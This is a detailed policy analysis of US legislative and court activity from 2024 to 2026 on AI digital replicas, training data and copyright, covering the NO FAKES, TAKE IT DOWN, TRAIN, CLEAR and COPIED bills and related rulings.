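At the forum, Sony had asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, while the studios had wanted one national rule. The 2026 bill gives each part of what it asked for. It would override state claims over digital replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, except claims under state replica laws that already existed on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law on cloned voices that Kyncl praised at the hearing, would therefore remain in force, but a similar law passed in 2026 would be overridden. States could also keep passing laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

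According to S&P Global, the technology trade group NetChoice complained that the bill leaves state replica laws intact and so fails to provide the promised national standard. The bill does leave the older state laws in place, so a film studio would still have to check those state by state.

On Coons's fifth issue, the bill creates no small-claims process. A person of modest means can send a takedown notice without a lawyer. A court must award reasonable legal fees to a plaintiff who wins, but someone has to pay for the case until then.

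### What a violation would cost

An individual who posts an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online service at least $25,000. An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules, but is still liable for a replica, would also owe at least $25,000 per work, however many copies it hosted. A service that made no such effort would owe $5,000 per copy, up to $750,000 per work. It would reach that limit, 30 times the $25,000 minimum, at 150 copies.

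A service may reach the limit well before 150 uploads, because the $5,000 applies to every copy, display and transmission, and to every instance of the replica being made available. If a court treated each viewing as a display, one video watched by 150 people would be enough. With very few violations the incentive reverses, because the careless service would owe $20,000 for four copies, which is less than the careful one owes.

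The $25,000 that a compliant platform could owe is a minimum, because an injured person can claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits if these come to more. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, incorrectly describes it as the maximum in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. A large user-upload platform could fall into the $750,000 tier through neglect, because the bill presumes bad faith if the platform fails to register an agent for notices within 90 days. S&P Global was therefore wrong to suggest that this tier is reserved for services that "willfully" leave material up.

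### The free-speech dispute

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The bill's exemptions partly address this concern, but a platform has to decide whether they apply before any court does. For example, a platform might receive a notice about a realistic video of a senator, which the uploader calls satire. It owes nothing if it removes the video, but at least $25,000 if it leaves the video up and a court later decides that the satire was not "bona fide". The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed that a replica was satire.

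The sponsors' main safeguard is the counter-notice, which lets the person who posted the material contest its removal. Ramsey asked for one in April 2024, and Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* reported that the 2026 version added it. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material point in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the issues in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation.

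The counter-notice procedure is harder on the uploader than on the complainant. A complainant can sign electronically, while the uploader needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary. The Free Speech Coalition pointed out that copyright law accepts an electronic signature for the same purpose. The platform must also wait at least 14 days before restoring the material, and may choose not to restore it. A successful counter-notice would often come too late for a joke about that week's news.

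Supporters consider these risks acceptable. The Recording Industry Association of America, in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, called the bill a "measured, vetted approach" that respects individual rights and limits costly litigation. Several technology companies that would have to follow the bill also supported it, including OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM. YouTube already recognises copyrighted uploads automatically, so the fingerprinting duty would probably burden it less than it would a small website.

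### The narrower law that passed

Blackburn chaired the next Senate hearing on the subject on May 21, 2025, in a different Judiciary subcommittee, the one on privacy, technology and the law. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Klobuchar says the bill should leave alone uses like that of the country singer Randy Travis, who used AI to record again after losing most of his singing voice to a stroke. She also reports that, two days earlier, President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a separate bill she sponsored with Ted Cruz of Texas.

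That act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not create a property right, so its sponsors did not have to settle licensing, inheritance or the effect on state publicity laws. Sheffner had recommended this kind of law in April 2024, when he said that Congress should fill any gap, such as pornographic deepfakes, with narrow legislation. The bill also had the first lady's support, which Klobuchar said got it through the House, where it had been in trouble.

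The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* records that Cory Booker blocked Cruz's request to pass the bill by unanimous consent. The Senate later passed it by that same procedure, so a bill can survive a single objection if its sponsors can satisfy the senator who made it.

### Committee approval and Cruz's objection

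Coons introduced S. 4591 on May 20, 2026, with 15 co-sponsors. The 16 senators were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats, and none had belonged to the Working Group. The Judiciary Committee approved an amended text by voice vote on June 18. No one voted against it, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reported that Cruz, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri raised First Amendment concerns at the markup, and that Alex Padilla of California remarked on the duties the bill places on platforms.

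According to a news story carried by ArcaMax, Blackburn also negotiated with the White House over a package that would override some state AI laws and include NO FAKES, the Kids Online Safety Act and age-verification rules. After the package stalled, she sought unanimous consent for NO FAKES alone.

Cruz objected on September 30, 2026. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting, said he thought the bill was not ready. He asked whether it could apply to satire from sites like The Onion or AI-generated images like those President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and markup. Cruz said he was happy to work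 with Blackburn but maintained his objection "at least as of now".

The bill explicitly exempts satire, so The Onion is a weak example if the concern is what a court would eventually decide. Cruz's concern is stronger for platforms, which would have to decide quickly, and at their own expense, what counts as satire. His TAKE IT DOWN Act also relies on platforms to remove material on request and has no counter-notice procedure, though intimate images are much easier to recognise than bona fide satire.

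Free speech may not have been Cruz's only reason. He and Blackburn had disagreed since 2025 over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and Raw Story reported that he told the president during the summer that her package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. Still, he had voiced First Amendment doubts at the June markup, before the September request, so his objection did not come only from that dispute.

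Coons's reply about hearings and markups was accurate, but committee work cannot overcome an objection on the floor. The sponsors would have to satisfy Cruz, attach the text to a bill that Congress must pass, or persuade Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota to give it floor time and then find 60 votes to end debate.

Congress has until January 3, 2027, to pass the digital replica bill. Its term ends that day, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, as the 2024 version did. Supporters could reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would get a new number and need committee approval again, and the House would have to start over on its companion bill. Tillis said in April 2024 that if the Senate could not act in time, it should at least "lay down a baseline" for the next Congress. He did not seek re-election in 2026 and will not be in the Senate when the new Congress begins.

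## Acting on training data and content provenance

Of the roadmap's requests that matter to creators, the one on likeness went furthest. The Judiciary Committee approved a bill on the subject, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The requests on training data and provenance had produced no law by December 2026.

| Roadmap request | Furthest result by December 2026 |
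|---|---|
| Training data, and transparency rules for it | A hearing and several bills |
| Legislation on content provenance | A bill |
| Executive-branch reports on provenance | A published study |
| Reports on AI and intellectual property | Published studies |
| Telling the public about AI systems | A bill on labels |
| Name, image, likeness and voice | A committee vote |

The table lists what happened after each request, but the request did not always cause it. None of the three main bills on training data mentions the roadmap.

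### The Copyright Office's reports

The Copyright Office divided its study of AI into three parts, starting with digital replicas. The second part, published in January 2025, addressed whether anyone can own the copyright in material that AI helped to make, a question Schumer had raised at the forum. The office found that copyright protects whatever a human author contributes, such as a drawing that remains recognisable after an AI program has altered it, or a creative arrangement of generated images. It found that writing a prompt is not enough, because with the tools then available the program still determined too much of the result. The office recommended no new law. That year, a federal appeals court also held that the Copyright Act requires a human author (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

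The third part of the Copyright Office's AI report, on training, came out on May 9, 2025. The office concluded that fair use would cover some training but not all. Training a model for research or analysis would probably qualify, but copying vast numbers of works to generate competing material probably would not, especially if the company obtained the works illegally. The office also accepted a disputed theory of harm called market dilution, under which a model can damage the market for romance novels by flooding it with new ones, even if none of them copies a particular book.

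The Copyright Office had said a digital replica law was urgently needed, but it wanted the licensing market for training data to develop without government intervention. It suggested that Congress consider a form of collective licensing only where that market failed.

The office released this part as a pre-publication version and said that a final one would follow, with no substantive changes expected. President Trump fired the office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. She sued, and Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, described the case as still under way in September 2026. Committees that had waited for the office's advice, as the roadmap suggested, got its conclusions on training but no final report.

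### The first court rulings

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training in June 2025. William Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but he did not excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claim. Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence if authors could prove it.

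The first appellate ruling came on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a now-defunct start-up, had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's decision. The headnotes came from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes and rejected Ross's fair use defence.

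The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted, but lawyers expected both sides in the generative AI cases to start arguing over the ruling almost immediately. Madigan (2026) expressed the rights holders' view in the title *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Ross's case is weaker than that of a company training a general chatbot on novels because Ross used Westlaw's material to compete with Westlaw. The decision binds only the federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while the best-known generative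 AI cases are in California and New York.

### The July 2025 hearing

The Judiciary Committee's main hearing on training data after the roadmap took place on July 16, 2025, three weeks after the San Francisco rulings. The Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, rather than the IP Subcommittee, held it under chairman Josh Hawley, who had mocked Schumer's first forum as a party for the technology industry. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), lists three senators present and five witnesses, none of them from an AI company.

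Hawley opened by calling AI training the largest theft of intellectual property in American history. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, testified that the company had downloaded more than 200 terabytes of pirated books and articles and distributed more than 40 terabytes to other users through file-sharing networks. He said company documents showed that Mark Zuckerberg had approved the use of pirated works. The novelist David Baldacci said his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in his father's style and within seconds received three pages with elements of nearly all his father's books.

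Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was the only witness to defend training as fair use. He pointed out that neither judge in San Francisco had found evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' books. He accepted that the defence might fail if a model often did so.

The hearing was mostly about how companies had obtained books, a narrower question than whether they need permission to train on them. Buying a paperback and scanning it is not piracy, and Alsup had found that practice lawful, though Baldacci would presumably still object to it.

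### Three bills on training data

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill five days after the hearing. On July 24, Peter Welch of Vermont, the third senator who had attended, reintroduced the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or TRAIN Act, which he had first introduced in November 2024. Publishers Weekly (2025) compared its method to the one copyright owners use in internet piracy cases. Blackburn, Hawley and Adam Schiff of California co-sponsored the bill. It went to the Judiciary Committee, on which they and Welch all sit.

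Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner would file a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a sworn declaration that she believes in good faith that a developer trained a generative model on her work. If the papers are in order, the clerk would have to sign the subpoena, and no judge would review it first. The developer would then have to promptly give her copies of her works that it used, or records that identify them "with certainty".

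If a developer does not comply with a subpoena, a court will presume that the developer copied the work unless the developer proves otherwise. An owner who requests a subpoena in bad faith risks court sanctions. Sony Music and IATSE had asked at the forum for a requirement that developers keep records, but the bill does not include one. It also does not explain what happens if a developer truthfully replies that it has no records.

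Record companies, performers, songwriters and authors all support the TRAIN Act, according to *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), from Senator Peter Welch's office. They have found it easier to agree on disclosure than on who should own a new right. Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a House version in January 2026. The Senate bill has not moved since it was referred to committee, according to *Contact Congress about S. 2455*, from the tracker Modern Action.

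In February 2026, Schiff and John Curtis of Utah introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or CLEAR Act. Anyone who uses a dataset to train or release a generative model would have to send the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each copyrighted work in it. The notice would be due at least 30 days before the model's release or commercial use, including use inside a company. Developers of existing models would also have to file after the Register issued regulations. The office would put every notice in a public database.

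The CLEAR Act covers only works that their owners have registered, along with certain older sound recordings. Much of what people post online would therefore not be covered, and a developer would have to work out which of perhaps billions of items are registered. An owner could sue a developer that failed to file and could recover legal fees, but the penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure would go to the Copyright Office.

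A developer's total penalties could not exceed $2.5 million a year. If each missing notice counts as one failure, a company could leave out a million books and owe as little as $5,000. If each missing work counts as one, the company would reach the cap at 500 books. Either sum is small compared with Anthropic's settlement, so a large developer would have more to fear from an injunction, which could stop it from using a work until it had filed the notice. AIP's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

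Hawley and Blumenthal's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let people sue anyone who used their personal data or copyrighted work, including for AI training, without their express prior consent. A successful plaintiff could recover the largest of actual losses, three times the defendant's profits from the use, or $1,000, and could also receive punitive damages. Consent to share material with third parties would count only if the company had named each of them in a separate notice. The National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) warned that the bill would make the fair use defence meaningless for AI companies.

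The bill's wording is also much broader than its sponsors' stated purpose. "Covered data" includes any information that relates to a specific individual, and the bill has no exemption for journalism or biography. Read literally, it would let a politician sue a newspaper for writing about him without permission. The right belongs to individuals, so a studio or record label might have no claim over works it owns. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and was still there in August 2025. Giella still listed it as a proposal in late November 2026.

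### What a novelist could find out

Suppose a novelist discovers, as Baldacci did, that a chatbot can produce a convincing imitation of her books. This does not prove that the developer copied them, because the model might have learned about her plots from reviews and summaries. She can ask the company, but current law does not require AI companies to disclose anything to creators, as the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Peter Welch's office, explains.

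An author can check whether her book is on the public list in the Anthropic settlement, or search for it in the pirate libraries that developers are known to have used. The list covers only one company, and finding the book in a pirate library shows only that a developer could have taken it. To learn more, she would have to register her copyright and sue, which may cost far more than the book ever earned. Her lawyers could demand the company's records only if the judge found her claim plausible.

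Under the TRAIN Act, she could request the records without suing. If the developer had used two of her novels, it would have to identify both, but it would not have to disclose anyone else's books. She could not share or publish the records without authorisation, even to help other writers.

She would know that the company had copied her work, but she would still have to sue for compensation and overcome a fair use defence. Under Alsup's approach, the outcome could depend on whether the company bought her novels or pirated them. The TRAIN Act would not require the company to say where it got them, although the file might contain clues. Under the CLEAR Act, she would not need the subpoena if her novels were registered and the developer had filed an honest notice. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give her a stronger claim, but no new way to find evidence for it.

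### Content provenance

In November 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published the executive-branch study that the roadmap had anticipated. The agency reviewed labels, watermarks and detection software and found that no single method was enough.

Heinrich is the only Working Group member who sponsored any of the bills described here. In July 2024, two months after the roadmap, he joined Blackburn and Maria Cantwell of Washington in introducing the COPIED Act. They reintroduced it in April 2025 as S. 1396. It went to the Commerce Committee, not Judiciary.

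The bill would direct the standards agency to develop technical standards for provenance information. Starting two years after enactment, companies that sell generative AI tools would have to let users attach this information to their files and make it hard to remove. Large platforms could not remove it. The roadmap had only asked committees to consider incentives for toolmakers and whether platforms needed a rule.

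The COPIED Act would also prohibit anyone from knowingly using a work that carries provenance information to train a commercial AI system without the owner's consent. Federal regulators, state attorneys general and owners could sue. A label meant to show viewers where a picture came from would therefore also bar training without consent. This would help a photographer who labels new pictures much more than a novelist whose unlabeled books developers have already copied. Giella counts the COPIED Act among the bills that would create liability for training on copyrighted material.

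Senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii and John Curtis reintroduced the AI Labeling Act, which would require clear labels on AI-made content and which the Authors Guild endorsed (Senator John Curtis's office's *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*). In their statement to the forum, the film studios had objected to a general labelling rule.

### Congress or the courts

The Trump administration wants Congress to leave the question of fair use to the courts. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House said it believes training on copyrighted material is legal, acknowledged that others disagree, and asked Congress to do nothing that would affect the courts' decision.

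The White House suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain with AI companies as a group, which antitrust law might otherwise prevent. At the July 2025 hearing, Dick Durbin had described how such a system works in music. He once part-owned a restaurant with live bands, and a caller told him he owed money to two licensing organisations for the songs the bands played. Durbin paid because the law required it. But the White House did not want Congress to address when AI companies need a licence, and a company that expects to win on fair use has little reason to bargain.

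On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief urging the judge handling the New York lawsuits against OpenAI to treat training as fair use. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, largely agreed with the filing and explained that the department separated training from any infringing material a model might later produce. Albanese (2026) reported in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department also argued paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage. The filing does not bind the judge. Fischer and Flynn reported that it surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, the two agencies whose reports the roadmap had told committees to review.

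At the July 2025 hearing, Lee made the best case for waiting. Fair use depends on facts that differ between companies, such as whether a model reproduces the works it was trained on, and a general statute would have to ignore many of them. He cited the Supreme Court's warning, in an earlier software case, against deciding more than necessary while technology is changing quickly. He also thought a mistake could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. If Congress had settled the question that summer, it would have done so before any appeals court ruled on it.

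The case for legislation is that courts cannot set up a licensing system or require a whole industry to disclose its training data. They also decide only the disputes that someone can afford to bring, and a settlement such as Anthropic's pays some authors without setting a binding precedent for the rest.

Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University told the same hearing that a review of more than 40 studies found that piracy reduces creators' income and that enforcement works. He doubted that Spotify and Netflix would exist if the file-sharing services Napster and Grokster had won in court. But those services lost under existing copyright law, so his example supports enforcing the law more than changing it. Bhamati Viswanathan of New England Law School, another critic of the AI companies, also thought that existing licensing practices offered a solution.

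Congress could require disclosure and still leave fair use to the courts, as the TRAIN Act would. The act's presumption concerns only whether a developer copied a work, not whether the copying was lawful, so it seems compatible with the White House's position. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill clearly is not. Blackburn has supported both approaches. She co-sponsored the TRAIN Act, and in March 2026 she released a broader draft AI bill, named after the president, that according to Giella would create liability for training on copyrighted works. The law firm Alston & Bird listed copyright among the main differences between her draft and the White House framework, which came out two days later.
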